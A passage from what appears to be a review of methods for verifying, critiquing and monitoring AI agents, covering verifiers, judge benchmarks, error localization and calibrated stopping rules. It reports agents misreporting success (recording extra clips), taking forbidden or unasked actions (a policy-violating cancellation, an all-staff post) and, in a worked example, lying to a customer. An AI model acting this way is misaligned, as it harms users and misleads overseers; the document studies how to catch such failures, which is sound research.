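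In one test, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

The next table compares this method with two others on tasks on a phone, a desktop computer and scientific software. One judged from only the instruction and the final screenshot, and the other wrote a checking script for each task. All three used the same Gemini model. The reference labels come from each benchmark's own checking program.

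| Environment | Missed failures, screenshot judge | Missed failures, script | Missed failures, VeriCUA | Successes VeriCUA did not pass | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (science) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

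The fifth column includes abstentions, which Sun and colleagues count as failures. A developer could send those runs to a person, who would have to judge between 18% and 30% of all runs. Access to stored data made the biggest difference to how many runs VeriCUA could decide. On phone tasks, it decided 45% of runs from the screen alone and 82% once it could also read files and databases, with no increase in missed failures.

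Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors are probably errors in the benchmark. In the desktop test, it passed 28 runs that the official checker had failed, and Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of these disagreements to mistakes by the checker. Correcting those mistakes would lower the rate of missed failures from 13.9% to about 5.5%.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with the same benchmark. Its verifier, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. It opens earlier screenshots if necessary, and examines the live machine only if the recording isn't enough to decide. On desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN's verdicts matched 83.1% of the labels from the benchmark's test scripts but 92.9% of the labels from people.

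The same Claude model completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks and judged 83.1% of the runs correctly. Cui and colleagues argue from this that verifying is easier than doing, but the two percentages have different baselines, since a verifier that always answered "success" would have been right 55.9% of the time.

The VAGEN training experiment is more persuasive. It trained a small agent with reinforcement learning, using different verifiers to supply the reward. The agent's success rate on the desktop tasks rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with the next best verifier. This is direct evidence that a more accurate verifier can produce a better agent, a link the CriticGPT paper had to assume for code.

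Live inspection needs permissions that an operator may not be able to grant. The phone test gave VeriCUA full administrative access to a simulated device. When it had only recordings, VeriCUA helped mainly with difficult cases. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a judge that made a single call to the same Gemini model. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the single-call judge.

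### Near misses in long runs

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tests whether judges notice when long, competent work answers a slightly different request. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair gives a finished, sensible-looking run that fails the request. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested.

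The recordings have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. Reviewers confirmed all 850 swapped combinations as failures, but dropped 327 of the 850 supposed successes because they could not resolve doubts about them. It seems that even when people deliberately follow a written instruction, whether they followed it is often disputable.

Some judges received the whole trajectory in a single prompt, with reduced screenshots, while others worked as agents and used tools to open selected parts. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools. It rejected 90.0% of the failures and accepted 71.8% of the successes, for an average of 80.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Like the Universal Verifier, it missed few failures but rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs. It opened only about 12 images per run.

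Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points from the 68.6% it achieved with the whole record at once, but lowered the score of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%. Qwen's errors also differed from GPT-5.5's. With the whole record, Qwen accepted 93.8% of successes but also 38.5% of failures. Two judges with similar average scores can therefore have very different effects on a training set if one rejects good runs and the other accepts bad ones.

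The researchers also removed parts of the input. Accuracy was no better than chance with only the instruction and the final screenshot, and 57.7% with only the instruction and the text log of actions. Without the instruction, the Qwen judge labeled 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped recordings successful, which confirms that the failures look like finished work.

Judges had particular trouble with side effects. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, passed a run in which the agent posted, unasked, to a company's all-staff channel. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the fault as a side effect in 24.1% of such cases, and no other judge exceeded 12.1%. These figures understate how often the judges caught bad runs, because a judge that rejected a run but called the fault a misunderstanding got no credit.

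The hardest items are hard partly because Lù and colleagues chose ones that three other models often misjudged. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the easier items. The benchmark also leaves out crashes, loops and aimless wandering, which are common when real agents fail and may be easier to spot. Its results therefore apply to near misses and don't measure a judge's error rate on ordinary agent runs.

### When scoring methods disagree

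The work discussed so far measures how well a verifier reproduces a human label or the verdict of a benchmark's checker. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines whether common scoring methods measure the same thing. It uses tau2-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop and can change database records. A written policy specifies which changes the agent may make.

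Im scored 2,160 conversations in several ways. The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a prepared answer. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls but not the prepared answer. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. However, it agreed with the native scoring only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the native scoring had failed. A developer who checked only the judge's consistency would have missed this disagreement.

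In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that airline policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation stayed polite, and the judge passed the run. Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations without knowing the automatic verdicts and found 11 changes that the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document in its prompt.

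A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy document, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The document made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

Im also tried a rule that uses no model and checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was nearly guaranteed, because a case counted among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for. On a broader and more informative measure, the rule caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Most of those it missed involved a change that the customer was entitled to but that the agent got wrong, such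 as by entering the wrong details. To use the rule, someone must also specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

In an estimated 81.8% of conversations, native scoring agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The corresponding estimates were 76.6% for the simple rule, 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 58.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. These results need some caution because the two annotators were Im and a colleague.

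Compliance with the policy was harder to judge. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels in about 68.8% of conversations, and none of the automatic methods beat that. Even after the annotators met to agree on a criterion and judged every conversation again, their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.31.

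## Finding and explaining the step where an agent went wrong

A critic can help a developer fix a failed run by identifying the step where it went wrong, which researchers call error localization, and explaining the mistake. This is harder than judging the run as a whole, because a failed run usually contains several mistakes and only some affect the result.

### Which error counts

The usual target is the critical error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put this definition in a formula. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The critical step is then

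t* = the smallest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

The steps before t stay as they were, and the definition assumes that the agent acts correctly after it.

In a hypothetical run, a customer wants to exchange a kettle and a lamp from the same order. The shop's policy allows only one exchange request per order.

1. The agent says that the order contains four items. It contains five, but no later step uses the number.
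2. The agent opens the wrong order, notices that it has no lamp, and opens the right one.
3. The agent submits an exchange request for the kettle alone.
4. The agent requests an exchange for the lamp, and the system refuses.
5. The agent tells the customer that the lamp is out of stock, which is false.

The first error is the miscount in step 1, which does no harm. The agent repairs its error in step 2. The critical error is step 3, because it uses up the only request. If a critic reported step 5, the most obvious falsehood, the developer would work on stock messages and leave the real problem unfixed.

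Taken literally, the formula does not exclude the miscount, because the run succeeds if someone corrects step 1 and the agent then does everything right. People who label runs therefore need a further rule. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical error as the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run by a team of agents, the web-browsing agent could not access a document, and Zhang and colleagues labeled step 3 as the error. But the coordinating agent then passed the job to a file-reading agent, and work continued. Barke and colleagues put the critical error at step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open a file that did not exist.

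Agents repair many of their own errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and counted only those that all three had marked. This gave 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Of the errors other than the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. These shares are rough, since the annotators agreed only moderately on what was an error (0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges) and less on what became of it (0.38).

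### Reading the whole log

The simplest method is to give a language model the entire log and ask it for the critical step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled, each for a single task. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents that browses the web and reads files.

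GPT-4o identified the exact step in about 13% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones. Random guessing would have scored 19% and 4%. Showing the model one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked somewhat better, with 15% to 26% on short runs and 7% to 9% on long ones. However, this method looks for the first error and stops before showing the model whether the agent repaired it. A third method had the model choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. Its results fell mostly between those of the other two.

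Newer models have since beaten those scores. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole logs, it found the exact step in 47% of the short runs and 28% of the long ones.

### Checking steps against rules

AgentRx collects evidence before a model chooses the step where the agent went wrong. It first derives rules from the agent's tool descriptions and, if there is one, the written policy. At each step, it adds rules based on what has happened so far. Each rule has a test and a condition for when the test applies. In one run, a shop's agent retrieved a list of products and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's number.

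A program checks the rules about structured data, and a language model checks the rest. AgentRx records every violation with the evidence for it. A judge model then reads the run, the violations and a checklist of questions about nine kinds of failure, and picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. The judge can dismiss a violation that looks wrong in context.

Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with GPT-5 as the judge. In customer service, exact-step accuracy rose from 29.9% to 42.7% with the violations. On Magentic-One runs, the best version of AgentRx scored 36.4%, against 32.6% for the judge alone. On short runs from a system that handles cloud-service incidents, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.5% with the checklist alone. The team tried several versions on each group of runs and reported the best, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

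A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of the work around it. The evidence pointed to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent, so AgentRx blamed the filter. This is the same mistake as blaming the false stock message in the invented run.

### Searching backwards through causes

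CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, tries to separate causes from symptoms by building a graph of the run. It divides the task into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide. Within each subtask, it records what each agent observed, thought and did, and the result. Links between steps show which earlier outputs each step used.

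For each subtask, CHIEF writes down the goal, the required inputs, the evidence to look for and the conditions for success. It then works backwards from the end of the run to find the subtasks that fell short, then the agents responsible, then the suspicious steps.

The last stage screens these suspected steps. If a step received sound inputs and produced a bad output, the error began there. If its inputs were already bad, CHIEF traces them back to the point where the data first went wrong. When agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the error to the planning agent if it kept giving the same instruction, and to the agent carrying out the plan if the planner kept trying new approaches. Finally, it drops errors that a later step repaired.

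The screening makes CHIEF considerably more accurate. When CHIEF also received the correct answer to each task, it found the exact step in 52.0% of Who&When's short runs and 29.3% of the long ones. Wang and colleagues measured 34.1% and 22.4% without the screening.

### Following each error to the end

TrajDebug, from August 2026, instead follows each error forward through later steps to see what happened to it. Because long logs are hard for models to read closely, it first writes three versions of every step, from detailed to very brief. When it examines a step, it uses the detailed version of that step and shorter versions of more distant steps.

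TrajDebug reports an error only if it can quote both the faulty words and the instruction, observation or earlier statement that they contradict. It then groups reports about the same underlying mistake and checks what happened afterwards. An error remains a candidate for the critical error if it caused an irreversible change or if its effects were still visible later in the run or at the end. A repaired error also remains a candidate if the repair took more than half of the run. A language model chooses the critical error from the candidates.

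One of TrajDebug's test cases is a 49-step run in which a customer with a $200 budget wanted to change some flights and perhaps upgrade to business class. TrajDebug reported 15 contradictions, grouped them into nine errors and kept four candidates. The earliest, at step 13, was a cost calculation that left out a $30 insurance fee. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. The booking system then charged for both flights, the payment failed, and the agent spent most of the remaining steps trying other ways to pay. TrajDebug and the human annotators both chose step 25, because correcting the fee would not have prevented the impossible upgrade that led to the payment errors.

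### How accurate the methods are

Qi and colleagues compared the methods on Who&When, AgentDebugBench and TrajErrBench, which they built from 400 customer-service runs and 86 long coding runs. AgentDebugBench has 200 failed runs on research questions, simulated shopping and simulated household tasks. None of the methods received the correct answer. AgentRx, CHIEF and TrajDebug all used the same Qwen3 model, and the table also shows that model's score when it simply read the log. The best-reader column gives the highest score among seven models that read the log, including Qwen3.

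| Runs | Average steps | Qwen3 reading the log | Best reader | AgentRx | CHIEF | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 | 42.1% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 48.4% |
| AgentDebugBench, research | 29 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | 42.8% | 52.5% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, long | 52 | 17.2% | 27.6% | 25.9% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
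| AgentDebugBench, shopping | 52 | 18.0% | 32.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| AgentDebugBench, household | 60 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 120 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 24.4% |

TrajDebug has the best average, 34.1%, but it misses the exact step in about two runs out of three. Some of its leads are small. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by one run out of 400 in customer service, and the best readers by six runs out of 86 in coding. The comparison with plain Qwen3 is more convincing, because both use the same model and TrajDebug did better in every row.

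AgentRx and CHIEF averaged 23.1% and 18.8%, below plain Qwen3's 25.7%. An elaborate procedure can apparently reduce accuracy outside the setting it was built for. CHIEF's worked solutions come from the two question sets that also supplied Who&When's tasks, which may be why it located only two of the 86 coding errors. CHIEF also scored lower in the retest than in its designers' own tests without access to the correct answers, where it reached 45.6% on short Who&When runs and 29.3% on long ones. The designers used a different model, and the competing team ran the retest, so neither set of figures is conclusive.

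Accuracy generally falls as runs get longer. When Qi and colleagues grouped all the runs by length, the other methods fell from between 35% and 50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest. TrajDebug stayed just above 20% on the longest runs. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a method choosing among 120 steps has many more ways to be wrong than one choosing among nine. Other factors also affect accuracy, since the research and customer-service runs in the table have almost the same average length but quite different scores.

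A guess that is a few steps off may still be useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps. On the long Who&When runs, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given the whole log, almost never named the exact step of the critical error but came within five steps of it 43% of the time.

The labels in TrajErrBench should be treated with some caution. Before choosing a step, annotators saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told what was wrong with the final result. Gemini's suggestions matched 76.8% of the final customer-service labels, but it scored only 52.5% when tested without that information. Knowing how a run failed surely helps a model find the cause, but some annotators may also have adopted Gemini's answer. In coding, the team dropped 24 of 110 runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step, so the benchmark leaves out the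 cases that people found most ambiguous.

### Right place, wrong reason

A critic that names the right step may still misdescribe the mistake. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found early evidence of this with *TRAIL*, a collection of 148 recorded runs in which experts labelled 841 errors. On research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.6% for locating errors, but 18.3% when it also had to give the right category. On coding runs, the figures were 23.8% and 5.0%. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for single tool calls in *CRITICTOOL*, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.1% at detecting faulty calls but 52.8% at identifying the type of fault.

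Checking the category is only a crude test of an explanation. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) instead had people grade the critiques directly. They recorded agents doing customer service for a simulated shop and data analysis in code. Three critics then examined every step: Qwen3-235B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with low reasoning effort, and the same OpenAI model with high reasoning effort. Each critic could see everything up to the step it was judging, but nothing after it. The critics were told to report any error, including an inefficient action, so a flag does not mean that the step caused the run to fail.

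Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each reviewed the flagged steps, with the whole run in view. They gave each critique one of three labels:

- **Spot on:** the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- **Poor reasoning but correct location:** the step contains an error, but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- **Should not have flagged:** the step contains no error.

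The three annotators graded 1,131 critiques from 225 runs. All three labelled 15 of the runs, and they divided the other 210 among themselves. Agreement on the shared runs was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). The annotators saw each critique before judging the step, so they may have graded persuasive critiques too highly.

Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest critic agreed with people on about 88% of locations and about 65% of explanations. Their published counts, pooled over all runs, give slightly lower figures. Qwen3 got the location right in 87% of its flags and both the location and the explanation right in 60%. For gpt-oss-120b with high effort, the figures were 84% and 58%. For both critics, roughly three in ten of the correctly placed flags came with a wrong or inadequate reason.

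The next table separates the two kinds of task. "Fully right" means that both the location and the explanation were correct.

| Critic | Customer service: flags | Right location | Fully right | Data analysis: flags | Right location | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 375 | 84% | 58% | 55 | 87% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 425 | 58% | 34% | 28 | 75% | 50% |
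| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 89% | 63% | 44 | 77% | 43% |

Qwen3 was the most reliable critic in customer service but the least likely to be fully right in data analysis. The high-effort critic did about equally well on both. The best critic for one kind of agent may therefore not be the best for another. However, the data-analysis figures are based on few flags. The team also kept only data-analysis tasks that two strong models could usually solve, and only one of the two agents worked on them.

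More reasoning effort helped in every respect that Counsel measured. With high effort, gpt-oss-120b produced 250 fully correct critiques, up from 157, and 68 false alarms, down from 187.

### What flagged steps cannot reveal

The annotators reviewed only steps that a critic had flagged, so they did not have to search every run for errors themselves. Counsel therefore measures precision, the share of flags that were right, but not how many errors the critics missed. If a run contains ten errors and a critic flags only the most glaring one and explains it well, its precision is 100%. The published grades also don't give a false-alarm rate, because they leave out the sound steps that each critic passed.

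The counts allow a limited comparison between critics because all of them examined the same runs. In data analysis, the high-effort critic produced 33 fully correct critiques and Qwen3 produced 19. In customer service, Qwen3 had high precision but produced only 129, compared with 217 from the high-effort critic. A developer who looked only at the percentages would choose Qwen3 and might miss many of the errors that the high-effort critic explained correctly.

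### When a person relies on the explanation

In the invented shop run, suppose a critic correctly flags step 3 but wrongly says that the agent should have asked the customer to confirm the request. The developer sees that something did go wrong there and adds a rule about confirmation. In the next run, the agent asks for confirmation and then submits the kettle alone again. The correct location makes the bad explanation easier to believe. If the critic had flagged a sound step, the developer might have found nothing wrong and ignored the critique.

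A developer who remembers the rule about one exchange per order would probably see the real problem immediately. The flag is still useful despite the bad explanation, because it saves the developer from searching the log. A bad explanation is more dangerous for someone who doesn't know the policy or can't follow the agent's code, and who therefore needs a critic most. Barke and colleagues warn that people may trust such a diagnosis too much, but neither they nor Pisupati and colleagues tested this. Counsel's annotators graded explanations but didn't use them to repair an agent. A direct test would give developers the same flagged steps with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, and compare their repairs.

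The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which an agent received diagnoses of earlier failures as advice for new tasks. Qi and colleagues found that TrajDebug's advice raised the agent's success rate in all three settings, by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Advice from a model that had only read the failed logs raised success by 3.9 points in the shop setting but lowered it by 3.0 in the airline setting. That drop was one task out of 33, so it is weak evidence that poor explanations do harm. The experiment also did not separate the effects of wrong locations from those of wrong reasons.

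AgentRx and TrajDebug attach evidence to each alleged error, which a reader can check. In the shop example, a critic that blamed a missing confirmation would have to cite a rule that requires one, and the developer could see whether the policy contains it. This check catches invented rules, but it doesn't reveal when a critic blames the wrong step. The safety filter in the Magentic-One run did block the agent at step 51, so a reader who checked only that fact would have accepted the wrong diagnosis. The reader would have had to go back through the earlier steps to find the false belief about the PDF.

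## Correcting or stopping an agent while it works

A critic that comments during a run may prevent a failure that it could otherwise only explain, but it has less information because it cannot see the later steps. It therefore cannot know whether the agent is about to notice a mistake and fix it. A false alarm also does more damage during a run than after it, because it can push an agent that was doing well off course instead of just wasting some of a reader's time.

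Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so a critic has to examine them before the agent carries them out, when there are no results to check. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected valid tool calls as incomplete because it expected to see their results. Explaining to the reviewer that a call is complete on its own cut needless rounds of review from 23% to 8%. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) can approve a proposed call, refuse it or ask a person a question, for instance when the action is irreversible and would have a large effect.

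Early warnings can help even when many are wrong. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares a proposed action with patterns from past runs and warns the agent of a likely error. The agent then chooses what to do instead. On simulated household tasks, the program labelled only 64% to 70% of actions correctly, but the warnings still raised the agents' pass rate by 14.69% on average across four benchmarks.

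### When interruptions do more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without interruptions. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let r be the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

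p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so interruptions help only if p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot on 50 household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interrupting it turned about 12% of would-be failures into successes (r) and about 56% of would-be successes into failures (d). The formula predicts that interruption raises the success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, interruption would lower the success rate of an agent that fails half its tasks by 22 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best kind of interruption raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

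The interruptions came from a small verifier that estimated the probability of failure. When its estimate passed 60%, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run. Given a failing and a successful example from tasks it had not trained on, the verifier rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But it improved none of the three agents on questions that require facts from several passages. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 3.6 points, Qwen3-8B between 2.3 and 7.3, and MiniMax-M2.1 between 25.5 and 29.3.

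Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps. An agent that had already found the right answer would often abandon it after a rollback and start searching, which set off more alarms. Replacing the standard warning with a short explanation of the problem, written by the agent's own model, did not solve this. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interruptions, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

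Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a perfect predictor, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail, could gain at most 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points. The interruptions were rather crude, and a critic that told the agent how to fix the problem might recover more runs.

A predictor can also look accurate because it detects which tasks are hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing runs of the same task, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs, tried different actions from the same point, and used the outcomes to train a system to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. On household tasks, this cut the average gap between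 the system's decision and the best available one from 0.51 to 0.09, but the gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small.

### Checking a copy of the environment

The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) can investigate a possible problem before it interrupts the agent. It works in a copy of the agent's environment, restored to the current step, with instructions to read but change nothing. It checks which requirements the agent has met, whether the agent's claims are true and whether anything blocks progress. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent a critique and one corrected next step. Otherwise it sends nothing. This resembles inspecting the live application after a run, except that the agent can still use the findings. The critic and the agent run on the same model, so the gains cannot come from using a stronger one.

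Li and colleagues replayed 1,864 runs and intervened at every step except the last, using this critic and three other kinds of help. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, all four kinds of help lowered the average score of successful runs when given at a random step. The average fell by up to 0.14 for a Gemma agent and 0.32 for a Qwen agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

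The team therefore trained a monitor to decide whether and when to intervene. It uses signs of the agent's uncertainty, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Its threshold is set so that it disturbs no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. The table shows the critic's gains under this monitor for the Gemma agent. In the last column, the monitor waits until the run ends and then rewinds to the step it chooses, without knowing whether the run succeeded.

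| Tasks | Score without help | Gain, critic during the run | Gain, critic after rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps | 69.0 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| Household tasks | 74.5 | +2.7 | +5.6 |
| Online shopping | 66.7 | +4.2 | +5.1 |

Waiting helped on all three, as expected if later steps contain useful evidence. But the two monitors also used different statistical models, so waiting may not explain the whole difference.

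Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. On household tasks, a monitor that rewound the run and let the agent continue with no message gained 4.6 points, compared with 5.6 for the critic. On shopping tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 5.1 points. The paper's headline gain of 7.8 points came from a different method, which gave the agent advice based on notes about its past failures. This advice beat the critic in all six comparisons with the Gemma agent.

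The best time to intervene often differed from the step with the error. In runs that an intervention could save, the most helpful interventions came around the middle, while the first step that a model judged incorrect tended to be in the last third. Even perfect error localization would therefore not be enough to determine when a critic should intervene.

Coding agents have gained more from critics. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, critics with 4 or 8 billion parameters advised six mostly larger agents every five or ten steps. The best trained critic for each agent raised its solve rate by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points on 500 Python repair tasks. All six agents failed at least 78% of these tasks on their own, so the critics had few successes to disrupt. The gains are probably a little overstated, because the paper reports the better of the two intervals for each pairing of agent and critic. One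 agent's solve rate fell from 20.4% to 16.8% with an untrained critic but rose to 34.8% with a trained one.

These critics gave only general advice, such as to stop repeating a failed command. When the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 served as critic and could suggest exact code, the agent solved 32 of 50 tasks, compared with 22 when Claude gave only general advice. Much of that improvement came from the critic writing the agent's code, since in 23 of the 50 tasks the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from the critic.

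### Limiting the chance of stopping a successful run

An operator can stop a run that seems bound to fail and save the compute the remaining steps would use. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that limits the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. The method works with any verifier that scores each step.

A calibrated verifier does not provide such a limit by itself. Suppose that 99% of runs get a score of 0.005 and the rest get 0.5, and that these scores are the true probabilities of success. Of 100,000 runs, 495 of the low-scoring ones and 500 of the others would succeed if left to finish. Stopping only the runs that score below 0.01 would still stop 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, almost half.

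E-valuator instead asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones. Let S₁, …, Sₜ be the scores up to step t. Let p₀ be the probability density of such a sequence among runs that fail, and p₁ its density among runs that succeed. The running evidence of failure is

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ), with M₀ = 1.

Suppose a verifier marks each step "low" or "high". Each step independently has a 60% chance of being marked low in a failing run and a 20% chance in a successful run. A low mark then multiplies M by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a high mark multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the operator accepts a 10% chance of stopping a successful run, the threshold is 1 / 0.1 = 10. With the marks low, low, high, low, M goes from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5 and 13.5, so the run stops at step 4.

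The guarantee follows from how M behaves in a successful run. There, 20% of marks are low and 80% are high, so the expected value of M after the next step is

M × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5) = M.

M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after each bet equals the amount before it. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and quits on reaching $10. If the chance of ever getting there is q, the average outcome is at least 10q dollars. A fair game cannot raise the average above $1, so q is at most 10%. In general, for a chosen level α,

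P(M ever reaches 1/α in a successful run) ≤ α.

This result is Ville's inequality, and it holds however many steps the run takes. If only the false-alarm rate at each step is fixed, the risk of a false alarm during the run grows with its length.

The scores do not have to be independent. Given the scores so far, the expected factor by which M changes in a successful run is

∫ [p₀(s | past) / p₁(s | past)] × p₁(s | past) ds = ∫ p₀(s | past) ds = 1.

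The p₁ terms cancel, leaving a probability density, which integrates to 1. In failing runs, evidence also accumulates as fast with this ratio as with any test of its kind, measured by the average growth of the ratio's logarithm.

### What the calibration data must provide

In practice, nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, they fit a simple classifier that predicts success from the scores so far, then use Bayes' rule:

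Mₜ ≈ [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

If the classifier gives an 80% chance of failure and 60% of all runs succeed, M is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6. The second factor corrects for how often runs succeed, so M reflects only the evidence in the scores.

An estimated ratio is no longer an exactly fair game, so a threshold of 1/α may let through too many false alarms. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from a separate group of n successful runs. It records the highest value that M reached in each run and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th value, where k is the smallest number for which

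P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

δ is the accepted risk that the calibration runs were unrepresentative by chance. The formula works because the k-th maximum can be too low only if at least k of the n runs fell below the true cut-off. Each run does so with probability at most 1 − α.

With 100 successful runs, α = 10% and δ = 5%, k is 96, so only four of the 100 calibration runs go above the threshold. This is fewer than the permitted ten, to allow for an unrepresentative sample. The threshold guarantees, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration runs, that the system will stop no more than 10% of future successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the exact one, but that the resulting threshold can catch more failures.

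The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, which is 29 for these settings. With 28, the threshold is infinite and the system never stops a run. The runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution as future successful runs. Repeated attempts at a few tasks would not be independent evidence about new tasks, and changing the agent, verifier or type of request requires recalibration. Even when the assumptions hold, the limit is an average over all successful runs, so the system could still stop most of the successful runs on a rare kind of task.

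The limit on false alarms also doesn't determine how many failures the system catches, which depends on the verifier. On the multi-passage questions, with α set at 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores with the same nominal limit stopped 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping cut token use by 16% but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. Few operators would accept that trade, although the verifiers in these tests were fairly weak.

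### Using reviews to train the agent

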